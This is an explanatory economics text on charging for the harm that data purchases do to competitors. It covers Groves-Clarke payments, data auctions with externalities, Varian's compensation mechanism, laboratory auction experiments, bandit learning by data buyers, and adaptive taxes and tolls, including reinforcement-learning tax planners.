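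Some authorities have acted to widen access to data. Cong and colleagues describe a 2023 Chinese antitrust case that ended an exclusive agreement between a dominant bond-data platform and the largest broker in the interbank market. Bond prices then became more accurate, but trading volume fell. But European law protects some firms from rivals that use their data. The EU's Data Act lets consumers have their data shared with other companies, but Abrardi and colleagues explain that those companies may not use the data to compete with the product that generated them.

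Neither example involves a platform that charges firms for harming competitors and compensates those competitors, so neither settles whether such a fee would be lawful. Even if the platform kept the money or gave it to consumers instead of rivals, the fee could still keep prices high.

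## Getting firms to reveal the harm they suffer

After a platform decides which losses to count, it has to find out how large they are. Firms know more about their own lost business than the platform does, but if the platform asks them, a firm that expects compensation or wants to keep data from a rival has a reason to exaggerate.

### Inflated claims

Under the net fee with a fee share of 1, A buys the dataset and pays 3 each to B and C. Suppose the platform relies on the firms' own claims instead of its predictions, and B says that A's purchase costs it 5.9. A's fee rises to 8.9, which is still below its net gain of 9, so A buys and B's rebate rises from 3 to 5.9.

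C can also claim 5.9. A would then owe 11.8 and stay out, so the buyers' total would fall from 3 to 0. B and C are in effect competing for shares of A's 9, and each does best by claiming whatever the other leaves.

Removing the rebate doesn't help. Under a gross fee, B loses 3 and gets nothing back when A buys, so B would rather stop the purchase. It can do this for free by claiming a harm of 7, which raises A's fee to 10.

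### Groves and Clarke payments

In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payments that make honest reporting the best choice. Each firm reports its net gain and the harm that each rival's purchase would do to it. The platform then carries out the set of purchases with the highest total reported gains minus total reported harms.

Under Groves's payments, each firm also receives the sum of the other firms' reported payoffs, or pays it if the sum is negative. The firm therefore ends up with

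its own payoff + the others' reported payoffs.

If the firm is honest, the platform maximises exactly this total. A lie can only make the platform choose something worse for the firm, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

In the three-firm example, the platform lets only A buy. A pays 6, the total harm to B and C. B and C each receive 6, which is A's gain of 9 minus the 3 that the other victim loses. Each firm ends up with 3, which equals the group's total net gain, but the platform pays out 12 and collects only 6, so it has to fund the other 6 from another source.

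Clarke's version recovers the money by also charging each firm the highest total that the others could have reached without it. A firm can't influence this charge, so reporting honestly is still its best choice. On net, each firm then pays for the effect of its report on the others.

| Firm | Others' best total without the firm | Others' total when A buys | Clarke payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (B buys) | −6 | 8 |
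| B | 6 (A buys) | 6 | 0 |
| C | 8 (A and B buy) | 6 | 2 |

Of the 8 that A pays, 6 is for the harm its purchase does and 2 is because its report helps to stop B's purchase. B would gain 5 from that purchase, while A and C would each lose 3. If either A or C were absent, the purchase would give the remaining firms a net gain of 2, so A and C each pay 2 for changing the decision.

B no longer gains by exaggerating. If it claims a harm of 5.9, A still buys and B still pays 0. If it claims 7, the reported total for A's purchase becomes 9 − 7 − 3 = −1 and the platform refuses it. The others then get 0 instead of 6, so B pays 6 to avoid a loss of 3.

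This protects the platform against one liar but not against two who cooperate. Suppose B and C each claim that A's purchase would cost them 100. Either claim is enough to block A, so withdrawing only one would not change the outcome. A stays out, B pays nothing, and C pays the same 2 as before. Two firms that already talk to each other could easily work this out.

### The cost of honest answers

The Clarke payments add up to 10, but the firms' total before payments is 3. If the money goes to someone else, all three firms do worse than they would with no fee.

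| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| Net fee with known harms | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Clarke payments | 1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |

The platform can't simply refund the money in equal shares, because B's claim affects how much A pays, and B would receive part of any increase. If B claimed 5.9 instead of 3, A's payment would rise from 8 to 10.9, and B's third of the revenue would rise by almost 1.

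Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that this problem is general. If firms' payoffs can be anything, no scheme can always choose the best outcome, make honesty a dominant strategy and have payments that add up to zero, all at once. They also showed that only Groves-type payments achieve the first two.

In a case with two firms, only firm A knows how much it would gain from buying a dataset, and only firm B knows how much the purchase would hurt it. A should buy if its gain is larger than the harm to B. The table gives the resulting surplus.

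| | Harm to B is 2 | Harm to B is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain is 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A's gain is 8 | 6 | 2 |

With two firms, Groves's payments cost the platform exactly this surplus. The platform can try to recover it by charging each firm an extra amount, which may depend only on the other firm's report. When A's gain rises from 4 to 8, the charge that depends on A's report must therefore rise by the same amount in both columns. But the surplus rises by 4 in the first column and 2 in the second, so no pair of charges can recover it in all four cases.

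The net fee avoids this result because Hossain and Chen assume that the platform can already predict the harm, which leaves only one column of the table. A pays B an amount equal to the known harm and decides for itself whether to buy, so the platform never has to combine A's private information with B's.

A platform that doesn't know the harm could settle for payments that make honesty a firm's best choice only if the other firms are honest too. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that such payments can balance if each firm pays for the average effect of its report, given what everyone believes about the others. Some firms may still prefer not to take part, a difficulty that also arises in bargaining under private information.

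Another option is to let someone outside the group keep the money, as the seller does in most data auctions. This leaves the buyers worse off but doesn't reduce total welfare.

### Auctions for prediction accuracy

*Towards Data Auctions with Externalities* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2020) studies a seller with many datasets and buyers who harm one another. Each firm's payoff could depend on which datasets every firm owns, so a full description of what it wants would be impractically long. With three firms and 20 datasets, there are 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion billion.

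Agarwal and colleagues assume that firms care only about how accurately they and their rivals can predict something, such as demand. They measure the improvement in firm i's accuracy by a number xᵢ, which is 0 with no data and 1 with all of it. Firm i's payoff before payments is

vᵢxᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ hᵢⱼxⱼ,

where vᵢ is what full accuracy is worth to the firm and hᵢⱼ is the harm it suffers if firm j has full accuracy. With three firms, each has to report only three numbers. The seller is now in effect selling a single good that it can copy for everyone.

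Firm i's accuracy adds xᵢ × (vᵢ − the harm i does to others) to the total. The firm should get all the data if the bracketed term is positive and none if it is negative. In the three-firm example, the bracketed terms are 3, −1 and −4, so only A gets the data. Giving B a half-accurate version would reduce the total by 0.5, because it halves both the benefit and the harm, unlike the year-old copies discussed earlier.

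Under this rule, the seller also doesn't need to know how each firm turns data into predictions, as long as more data never makes the predictions worse. The seller can decide about each firm separately because copies are unlimited. If it had only one copy, the firms would have to compete for it.

The model covers only separate harm. If the harm depends on how similar two firms' predictions are, the best design may give firms different versions of the data.

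### Harm suffered and harm caused

The design also depends on whether each firm knows the harm it suffers or the harm it causes. In one model by Agarwal and colleagues, two firms sell similar products at fixed prices and use data to improve quality. A firm's loss from its rival's improvement is proportional to its own profit margin and to how much the rival's advertising makes customers notice quality. Each firm knows the harm it suffers if margins are private and advertising is public, and the harm it causes if margins are public and advertising is private.

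When firms know the harm they suffer, Clarke's payments make honesty a dominant strategy, never require the seller to pay anyone, and leave no firm worse off than if it had refused to take part. A firm can still end up with a negative payoff, because refusing doesn't protect it from its rivals' purchases. In the three-firm example, C ends up with −5 and takes part because refusing would leave it with −6.

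The seller has a harder problem when firms know only the harm they cause. No firm wants to admit that it is harmful, because it could lose the data and would gain nothing. The harm a firm causes doesn't affect its own payoff, so the seller can't find a payment that a harmless firm would accept and a harmful one would refuse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no auction can always reach the best outcome in this case. The seller has to ignore what firms say about the harm they cause and use the average harm instead.

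For example, suppose A's purchase does total harm of either 2 or 12 with equal probability, and only A knows which. If A gains 9 from buying, it should buy only when the harm is 2, for an average net gain of 3.5. The seller compares 9 with the average harm of 7 and lets A buy in both cases, so the average net gain is 2. If A gains 6, the seller always refuses, although letting A buy when the harm is 2 would give an average net gain of 2.

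A firm may even hide how much it wants the data. If firms that value data highly also tend to do the most damage, a high bid is evidence that the bidder will do a lot of damage.

### Paying a seller to withhold data

A seller who wants revenue can exploit the harm by charging firms both for data and for keeping it from their rivals. The seller enforces payment by threatening to give the data to all the rivals of any firm that refuses to take part.

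Suppose a firm's value for the data is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Only the firm knows this value, but everyone knows how much harm its purchase would do. Agarwal and colleagues' formulas then give the seller's best policy.

| Total harm to rivals | Price to the firm | Chance that it buys | Average revenue from the firm | Average revenue from its rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
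| 0 | 6 | 50% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 25% | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 12 | 12 | 0% | 0 | 12 | 12 |

As the harm grows, the seller supplies the firm less often and earns more. When the harm is 12, the seller sells nothing and collects 12 from the rivals for withholding the data. When the harm is 6, the buyers would be best off if the seller supplied the firm whenever the firm values the data at more than 6, which is half the time, but the seller supplies it only a quarter of the time.

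The three-firm example shows how strong the threat can be. Suppose the seller knows every firm's numbers and can set a separate price for each instead of charging 2. If purchases did no harm, it could collect at most 11 + 7 + 4 = 22. When each purchase harms each rival by 3, it can collect 24 while selling one copy fewer. It supplies A and B, and threatens each that if it refuses to buy, both its rivals will get the data, leaving it with a payoff of −6. A pays 14 for data worth 11 because paying also keeps the data from C, and B pays 10 for data worth 7 for the same reason. C buys nothing, and all three firms end up with −6.

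The idea is older than data markets. Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti studied it in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996), where each buyer has private information about the harm it does to others. They found that the seller may profit most by selling nothing and still charging the buyers, according to the summary in *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022).

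A seller's threat to supply a buyer's rivals is stronger when the item can be copied. Suppose an item is worth 4 to each of three buyers, and each owner does harm of 5 to each of the others. If there is only one item, a buyer who refuses to pay faces one rival who owns it and loses 5. The seller can therefore collect 5 from each buyer, or 15 in total, for keeping the item. If the seller can make copies, a buyer who refuses faces two rivals who own copies and loses 10, so the seller can collect 10 from each, or 30 in total.

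These payments make sense only if the seller keeps its word, which is hard for a data seller to guarantee. The threat to supply the rivals must also be credible, but this is easier for a data seller because it would usually want to supply them.

Finding the most profitable auction is difficult when firms know only the harm they suffer. Agarwal and colleagues show that the problem is at least as hard as selling several different items to one customer, because keeping the data from each rival is like a separate item. Suppose keeping B out is worth either 1 or 2 to A, with equal probability, and keeping C out is independently worth 1 or 2 to A with the same odds. If the seller charges for each separately, it can earn 2 on average. If it sells only the exclusion of both, at a price of 3, A accepts three times out of four and the seller earns 2.25 on average. In harder cases, the most profitable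 plan can involve an infinite number of lotteries. Agarwal and colleagues therefore solve simpler versions, such as one where whether a firm gets the data depends only on its own value and the harm it does.

For a platform that wants to help buyers, the revenue results are mainly a warning, because a seller who runs the auction for profit has no reason to want its customers to harm each other less.

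### Information that buyers can ignore

Payments for exclusivity are limited because a firm that gets no data can still guess what a customer wants. Bonatti and colleagues study a data seller who knows which of two products a customer prefers and advises competing merchants on which one to offer. A merchant earns its profit margin by offering the right product. It loses a fraction of that margin when its rival does the same, and the fraction measures how strongly the two compete.

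To give one merchant an exclusive advantage, the seller would like the other to be wrong every time. But a merchant who always received wrong advice would do the opposite of what it advised. If both products are equally popular, a merchant without advice is right half the time, so merchants follow advice only if it is right at least that often. If 70 percent of customers prefer one product, the advice has to be right at least 70 percent of the time.

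The seller can still choose when to give correct advice. Suppose margins are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, both products are equally popular, and a merchant loses half its margin when its rival is right. The table shows the advice to merchant 2 that gives the two merchants the largest total.

| Merchant 1's margin | Merchant 2's margin | Harm to merchant 1 if merchant 2 is right | Best advice to merchant 2 if it always obeyed | Best advice it will follow |
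|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 9 | Right | Right |
| 18 | 4 | 9 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | Wrong | Right |

In the last row, correct advice does more harm than good. But merchant 2 has to be right at least half the time, and the least harmful way to ensure this is to give it correct advice whenever merchant 1's margin is below the median of 10. Merchant 2 doesn't know merchant 1's margin, so it can't tell when the advice is wrong.

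If the fraction is greater than 1, the merchants are in the same position as the two students in the rat race. When their margins are similar, their combined profit would be higher if both were wrong, but neither would follow advice that was wrong too often. Fiercer competition therefore makes exclusivity more valuable but harder to provide. Because merchants won't follow advice that is wrong too often, a profit-seeking seller can't keep weaker merchants as badly informed as it would like, which reduces the damage it can do. It can still charge some merchants for advice that is no better than a guess, because they are paying to make their rivals less well informed.

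This limit applies to advice and predictions. A seller of raw data doesn't usually send false records to the firms it excludes, but those firms can still guess. If a rival guesses right half the time without the data, withholding it removes only half of the harm the rival would do if perfectly informed.

### Firms that know each other's harms

Long-standing competitors may know well how much they harm each other, even if the platform doesn't. Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, designed a two-stage "compensation mechanism" for such cases. In the first stage, each side names a price for the harm. In the second, the firm that causes the harm decides how much of it to cause.

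For example, the factory from the section on Pigou's tax has a marginal benefit of 12 − q and causes its neighbour marginal harm of q, so the best quantity is 6.

1. The neighbour names the tax per unit that the factory will pay. At the same time, the factory names the compensation per unit that the neighbour will receive.
2. The factory chooses its quantity. It also pays a penalty that grows with the difference between the two prices.

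Neither side sets the price that it pays or receives. The factory wants to avoid the penalty, so it tries to name the same price as the neighbour. The neighbour uses the tax to steer the factory towards the quantity the neighbour prefers.

Suppose both name 9. The factory then chooses 3 units, and the neighbour receives 27 for harm of 4.5, a gain of 22.5. But the neighbour would like more smoke at that rate. If it lowered the tax to 3, the factory would choose 9 units, and the neighbour would receive 81 for harm of 40.5, a gain of 40.5. So 9 can't be an equilibrium. If both name 6, the factory chooses 6 units and the neighbour gains 36 − 18 = 18. Any other tax would leave the neighbour with less. If it named 9, for instance, the factory would choose 3 units and the neighbour would gain only 18 − 4.5 = 13.5.

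The prediction requires both sides to think ahead, because the neighbour has to work out how the factory will respond to each tax. Economists call the result a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that everyone's plan remains best at every stage. In equilibrium the prices match, so nobody pays a penalty and the tax exactly covers the compensation. This is consistent with Green and Laffont, because honesty is not a dominant strategy here and each side has to know the other's payoffs.

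If the two sides collude, they can take money from the platform by naming a high compensation and a low tax. A large enough penalty prevents this. Another version, for three or more firms, has no penalties and has a third party name each price. C states how much A's purchase harms B, and B states how much it harms C. If both say 3, A buys and pays 6, B and C each receive 3, and the payments balance.

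The third-party version seems fragile for a single yes-or-no purchase. Once B and C are fully compensated, neither cares whether A buys. Neither loses anything by naming a price that blocks A, so even a small grudge could lead one of them to do it.

### Laboratory tests

For situations like the rat race, Varian also proposed a simpler version in which each side offers to pay the other for cooperating. Early experiments by James Andreoni and Varian were encouraging. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) describe the mechanism as a complement to Coase's bargaining and tested it further in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. Pairs of participants first chose binding amounts to pay each other for cooperating, then saw both amounts and decided whether to cooperate.

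In the games studied, payments could make cooperation stable but could not guarantee it. Suppose two firms would both do better if neither bought a dataset, and each has offered the other a payment of 3 not to buy it.

| A firm's payoff | Rival stays out | Rival buys |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out, no payments | 0 | −6 |
| Buys, no payments | 2 | −2 |
| Stays out, with payments | 0 | −3 |
| Buys, with payments | −1 | −2 |

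Without payments, buying is a dominant strategy. With payments, each firm does better to stay out if its rival stays out and to buy if its rival buys. The firms can therefore end up with payoffs of 0 each or −2 each, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Charness and colleagues found that participants cooperated much more often when they could offer payments. Cooperation was most likely when the two payments were equal. It was also more likely when the payments brought the participants' earnings closer together, which the theory doesn't predict for people who care only about money. Firms may care less about fairness than laboratory participants do, so the results may not apply to them exactly.

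Auction experiments have examined whether victims will pay to stop a harmful buyer. In *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities*, Hu, Kagel and colleagues (2013) put three bidders in each auction. If the "entrant" won, the two "regular" bidders both suffered a loss. Either regular bidder could prevent this by winning, but each would rather the other paid for it, just as A and B would each rather the other paid C to stay out.

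In one format, the price rose until only one bidder was left. Regular bidders often dropped out before the price reached what the item was worth to them, hoping the other regular bidder would beat the entrant. Hu and colleagues call this free riding "substantial, though incomplete". Their *Online Appendix to "Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities"* (2012) reports a cluster of regular bidders with item values between 0 and 50 who dropped out at or near a price of zero, as the theory predicts.

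The other format used sealed bids, and the winner paid its own bid. A regular bidder couldn't see whether the other was still competing, which made waiting riskier. Regular bidders bid more aggressively than the entrant, and both types bid more than in auctions without the harm.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities*, tested sealed-bid auctions in which the bidders knew one another's values. One bidder's win either helped or hurt the other two. The risk was free riding when the win hurt them, and failure to coordinate on letting that bidder win when it helped them. Failures to coordinate were more common than free riding, and Park and colleagues suggest that people respond more strongly to harm than to benefits.

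These experiments had two or three participants, and the harm came from the experimenter's instructions. The results suggest that victims respond to harm, but that a platform shouldn't infer its size directly from ordinary bids. A victim who leaves the blocking to someone else bids too little, and one who fears nobody else will do it may bid far more than the data are worth.

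## Setting the fee while buyers and platforms are still learning

A firm often learns what a dataset is worth only by buying and using it. It may also need to buy more than once, because sellers often grant access for a fixed period and some data, such as weather records or counts of passers-by, soon go out of date. Hossain and Chen therefore also study a repeated market. In each round, every buyer places an order, pays or receives the net fee, and sees how the order turned out.

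### What a buyer has to learn

With k sellers there are 2ᵏ possible bundles, or about 1.05 million for 20 sellers. In every round, a buyer must choose between the best bundle it has found so far and another that might be better. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds.

The harm is separate, so a buyer's best bundle is the one with the highest average net gain minus α times the predicted harm to others. Rivals' orders don't affect this average, so the buyer has a fixed target even while its rivals experiment. With joint harm, the target would move whenever a rival changed its order, and Hossain and Chen leave that case open.

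A buyer's regret over T rounds is the total score it misses by not buying the best bundle in every round. This is separate from the group's welfare regret. If the best bundle scores 0.6 and the buyer spends ten rounds on one that scores 0.4, its regret is 2. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round approaches zero.

The upper-confidence-bound rule is a standard way to do this. The buyer takes each bundle's average score so far, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and buys the bundle with the highest sum. The bonus shrinks each time the buyer tries that bundle. For example, a bundle with an average of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.3 beats one with an average of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.1. If the chosen bundle then scores poorly, its sum falls and the buyer returns to the other one. But the rule requires trying every bundle at least once, so few firms would use it when there are a million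 bundles.

Datasets overlap, so a buyer cannot value every bundle by learning one value for each of the k datasets and adding them up. Hossain and Chen assume only that similar bundles have similar effects. The distance between two bundles is the share of the k datasets on which they differ, so bundles that differ in 3 of 20 datasets are 0.15 apart. The net gains from two bundles can differ by at most this distance, and so can the total harms. With 20 sellers, adding one dataset can change the net gain by at most 0.05, on a scale where no bundle is worth more than 1. This excludes a market with one outstanding dataset and 19 ordinary ones. A looser version of the assumption would allow such a market, but the guarantees would be weaker.

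### The zooming algorithm

Hossain and Chen adapt an algorithm by Robert Kleinberg, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Eli Upfal that uses these similarities.

1. The buyer picks one bundle at random and makes it active.
2. Each active bundle has a confidence radius of √(12 log T / (m + 1)), where m is the number of times the buyer has bought it.
3. An active bundle covers all bundles whose distance from it is no larger than its radius. If the active bundles leave any bundle uncovered, the buyer makes one of those active too.
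4. The buyer orders the active bundle with the highest average score plus twice its radius, then returns to step 2.

The buyer orders good bundles often, so their radii shrink and nearby bundles become active. It soon stops ordering poor bundles, so their radii stay large and it never examines their neighbours closely.

The radii work for a proof but are too large for practical use. Suppose a firm buys data every day for 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The radius of its first bundle falls below 1 only after 110 purchases. No two bundles are more than 1 apart, so the firm would spend its first 110 days buying the same randomly chosen bundle. A real firm would use much smaller radii and give up some of the guarantee.

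### The two bounds on regret

The algorithm's guarantee depends on how scores vary among bundles.

| How scores vary | Regret grows no faster than | Exponential factor for 20 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case: every bundle's score is within 1/k of the best | √(2ᵏ T log T) | 2ᵏ ≈ 1,050,000 |
| Scores fall steadily with distance from the best bundle | k(√(kT log T) + 2^(0.58k) log T) | 2^(0.58k) ≈ 3,100 |

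In the worst case, the algorithm does no better than the ordinary rule, because even neighbouring bundles are too far apart for distance to help. The better bound requires a bundle at distance D from the best one to score between 2D − 2/k and 2D less. With 20 sellers, a bundle that differs from the best in five datasets would have to score 0.4 to 0.5 less. Under this condition, the exponential factor is much smaller and multiplies only log T, which grows very slowly.

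The worst case is limited, because with 20 sellers a buyer who chose at random would lose at most 0.05 per round. The better bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about 30 million rounds, even without the constants that the formula leaves out. These are upper limits, and a firm that reads a dataset's description before ordering starts with more information than the model gives it. Hossain and Chen also point out that buyers usually compare only a few sellers. With five, there are only 32 bundles to try.

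### Welfare while buyers learn

The buyers' losses as a group also include harm that the fee leaves uncorrected. Theorem 4 limits the total welfare regret over T rounds to

2nT(1 − α) + 2TΔ + nR,

where n is the number of buyers, Δ is the platform's prediction error from the one-shot result, and R is the limit on each buyer's regret.

Dividing this by T gives 2n(1 − α) + 2Δ + nR/T. Only the last term shrinks as buyers learn. Buyers still ignore a fraction 1 − α of the predicted harm in every round, however well they know their own values, and the platform's errors still distort their choices. The first two terms shrink only if α approaches 1 and the predictions improve.

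With ten buyers, exact predictions and an α of 0.6, the first part is 8 per round. Applying the argument of the one-shot proof to each round separately can halve the limit. An order that scores r less than the buyer's best one adds at most r to the loss that the one-shot proof already allows. The total is then at most nT(1 − α) + αTΔ + nR, and the first part is 4 per round.

Hossain and Chen suggest raising α over time. Buyers would run the algorithm in phases of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, so they wouldn't need to know T in advance. In each phase, the platform would set 1 − α to roughly the buyers' average regret. Suppose a buyer's regret over a phase is twice the square root of the number of rounds:

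| Rounds in the phase | Buyer's regret | Average per round | Fee share α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The loss from uncharged harm then shrinks as fast as the loss from learning.

With exact predictions, the bound is lower when α is 1 from the start, so it does not show that a low α is better at first. With a low α, the platform intervenes little while buyers are exploring, which Hossain and Chen consider a practical advantage.

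A better reason for starting low is that the platform is learning too. If it charges the three firms too little, some of them still buy, and the platform can study the results and raise its estimate. If it charges so much that nobody buys, it has no purchases to help it discover the mistake.

### Charging for the harm that people currently cause

A regulator who doesn't know the right tax could set it equal to the current marginal harm, wait for people to respond, then measure the harm again and adjust the tax. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, warned that this process may never settle. For example, the factory with a marginal benefit of 12 − q and a marginal harm of q causes a marginal harm of 12 when untaxed. A tax of 12 reduces q to 0, so the marginal harm also falls to 0, the regulator removes the tax, and the cycle repeats.

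Smaller steps solve this problem. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, use the rule

new tax = (1 − β) × old tax + β × current marginal harm,

where β is between 0 and 1. With a β of 1/4, the tax on the factory goes from 0 to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63, approaching the correct level of 6. The operator should adjust the tax more slowly than people adjust their behaviour, so that it measures the harm after they have mostly responded.

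The operator needs to know the marginal harm at current behaviour, but not how people learn or what they would do under other taxes. It also doesn't need to know people's private costs if each person's costs depend only on their own choice. In Maheshwari and colleagues' example of electricity users, the operator only needs to measure how consumption affects the cost the users share.

Many earlier methods change the tax in whichever direction seems to reduce total cost, and they can get stuck. At a tax of 15, the factory produces nothing, and lowering the tax to 14 makes no difference, so an operator looking for small improvements would leave it at 15. The rule based on harm would cut the tax to 11.25, because the current marginal harm is 0, and the factory would start up again. Maheshwari and colleagues found a two-road network in which nearly all the points where these earlier methods settle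 are inefficient.

If each tax leads to a single equilibrium and the total cost has a single lowest point, their own rule can stop only at the best outcome. For road tolls, they prove only that the rule reaches the right tolls if it starts close enough to them.

Without these conditions, the starting tax can determine the outcome. In the example of the laundry that closes at 8 units of smoke, there are two local optima for society, at taxes of 0 and 10. Suppose the laundry can reopen whenever the air is clean enough. If the tax starts at 5, the factory chooses 7 units, the laundry stays open, and the tax rises towards 10, the better of the two optima. If the tax starts at 3, the factory chooses 9 units, the laundry closes, and the tax falls to 0.

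### Fixing a target and adjusting the charge

Baumol and Oates doubted that anyone could keep recalculating the marginal harm from pollution, which includes damage to health and scenery. They proposed that the regulator choose a standard, such as a maximum level of sulphur dioxide in a city's air, and raise a uniform charge on emissions until the city meets it. The regulator then needs to measure only the pollution, not the harm it causes.

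The charge meets the standard at the lowest cost. If factory A can cut its emissions for a tenth of factory B's cost, A makes most of the cuts, and the regulator doesn't have to know either cost. Baumol and Oates cite a calculation by Kneese and Bower in which uniform charges achieved a given water quality for about half the cost of direct controls.

Singapore adjusts its road charges in a similar way. It resets them every quarter, aiming for speeds of 45–65 km/h on expressways and 20–30 km/h on main roads, according to the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank.

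A data platform could use the fee to limit the number of copies. If its target in the three-firm example were one copy, it would raise the fee until only A still bought. The firm with the most to gain would keep buying, even though the platform never learned any firm's net gain. But the platform can't use this process to determine whether one copy is the best target. Baumol and Oates accepted that their standards were somewhat arbitrary and recommended them only where the existing harm was clearly large and feasible cuts would greatly reduce it. Counting copies also measures harm less precisely than testing the air does, because two copies of the same dataset can do very different amounts of harm.

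### Prices that change with behaviour

If the regulator knows how harm depends on behaviour, it can publish a formula and let the price adjust by itself. Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, considers a planner who knows how traffic slows each street and can count the cars, but doesn't know how much any driver values a trip or which driver takes which route. Asking drivers for their valuations and assigning them routes would fail, because a driver sent on a detour could take the short route anyway.

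In Sandholm's scheme, the planner sets a toll on each street equal to the delay that one more car currently causes. For the 100 commuters, the toll should be half a minute for every car on the road. With 40 drivers, the toll is 20 minutes, which brings the total for driving to 60 minutes, compared with 40 by train, so people switch to the train. They stop switching when 20 drivers remain, which is the best number. The planner can then fix the toll at its current level of 10 minutes.

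The planner doesn't need to know how long the train takes. If the train slowed to 50 minutes, the same formula would lead to 30 drivers, which would then be the best number.

This works even if people aren't very clever. Sandholm requires, roughly, that options with higher payoffs attract more people over time. The formula turns the commute into a potential game whose potential rises with total welfare, so people's own adjustments lead towards the best outcome.

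Sandholm (2005), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, extends this to other kinds of harm, such as pollution and congested computer networks. The main condition is that the total payoff from the effects people have on each other is concave, meaning that its graph has no lower peaks where behaviour could get stuck. He shows that several models of harmful externalities satisfy this condition.

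If the condition fails, there can be several equilibria, and the starting point can determine which one people reach. Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, shows that occasional mistakes then help. In his model, people usually choose the best option, and mistakes that cause large losses are much rarer than those that cause small losses. If mistakes are rare enough, the group eventually spends nearly all its time at the best outcome.

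Buyers can take a very long time to reach a better arrangement. The two city retailers stuck with each other's local lists under a gross fee could escape if one mistakenly let its list lapse, which costs it only 1, and the other then switched to its own local list. If a retailer makes this mistake once in about 150 decisions, the pair needs about 300 decisions on average to escape, or 150 years if each makes one decision a year. A platform that recommended the better arrangement would greatly shorten the wait.

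### Tolls learned from traffic

*Watch and Learn* (2015) develops a method for a planner who doesn't know how traffic slows each street. The planner adjusts tolls until traffic matches a target pattern, finds the resulting total congestion, and uses it to choose the next target. The method requires two sets of assumptions about delays, one to ensure that tolls can produce the target pattern and another to ensure that the search finds the best pattern.

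Traffic also changes while the authority learns. In *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021), cars arrive and leave at random, and tolls that follow the marginal delay still lead to the efficient amount of traffic in the long run. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) simulates a small network where a shortcut makes the average trip slower. Without a toll, half the drivers take the shortcut and the average cost is 8.5. A toll that adjusts as drivers learn can nearly empty the shortcut and bring the average cost close to 8, even if the operator doesn't know exactly how drivers trade money against time.

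Differences between drivers are harder to handle. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) explains that if some people value their time more than others, tolls equal to the marginal delay can make congestion worse than no tolls on some networks. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) cites a result that marginal-cost tolls bring no improvement if delays rise linearly with traffic and the toll itself counts as a loss. The three firms have a similar problem under a gross fee if nobody counts the platform's revenue. They don't have the problem of differing values of time, because their gains and losses are all in money.

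### Taxes learned among software agents

Researchers have also let software learn the tax while other software learns to respond. In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Each agent learned to maximise its own reward after tax. A separate "tax planner", with access to the whole game and every action, set taxes and allowances for each agent and learned to maximise the agents' total reward.

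In the Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 for opening a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, which costs each of them 1. With two agents, the highest total reward is 9. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed because each waited for the other to pull the lever. The tax planner taxed the agent that opened the door and paid those that pulled the lever. With the planner, agents quickly reached the highest total reward in games of two and three agents.

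In Cleanup, a harder game, agents earn rewards by picking apples, which stop growing if nobody clears away waste. One of the five agents became a full-time cleaner, two picked apples full time and two did both. The planner taxed the apple-pickers heavily and paid the cleaner.

These taxes are not necessarily Pigouvian, because Hua and colleagues define an agent's externality as the fall in everyone's total reward, including the agent's own. When one student in the rat race works hard and the other relaxes, the hard worker gains 0.3 and the other loses 0.5, so the total falls by 0.2. A charge of 0.2 would not stop the hard worker, but a Pigouvian charge equal to the other student's loss of 0.5 would. The planner can still succeed in the experiments because it can learn whatever rates raise the total. The theorem that connects those rates to the definition leaves out agents' influence on one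 another, which is the difficult part of joint harm.

Researchers have also tested learned planners on income taxes, which are not charges for harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the AI Economist, an earlier system that also has a planner and a population of learning agents. In a simple economy, it matched the economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula for the best income tax. In a more complex economy with four agents, it beat a version of that formula by 8 percent on total welfare.

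Planners based on language models have had mixed results against the Saez formula. *LLM Economist* (2025) reports about the same social welfare as the formula, while *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a better social outcome, with more equality and little loss of productivity. According to the survey, such rankings depend on how one measures welfare and which responses the simulation allows.

Highly skilled agents in the AI Economist also learned to avoid tax by shifting income over time. Firms might similarly stock up on data that keep their value if a platform announced that α would rise. Hossain and Chen's model excludes this because buyers must pay again in each round.

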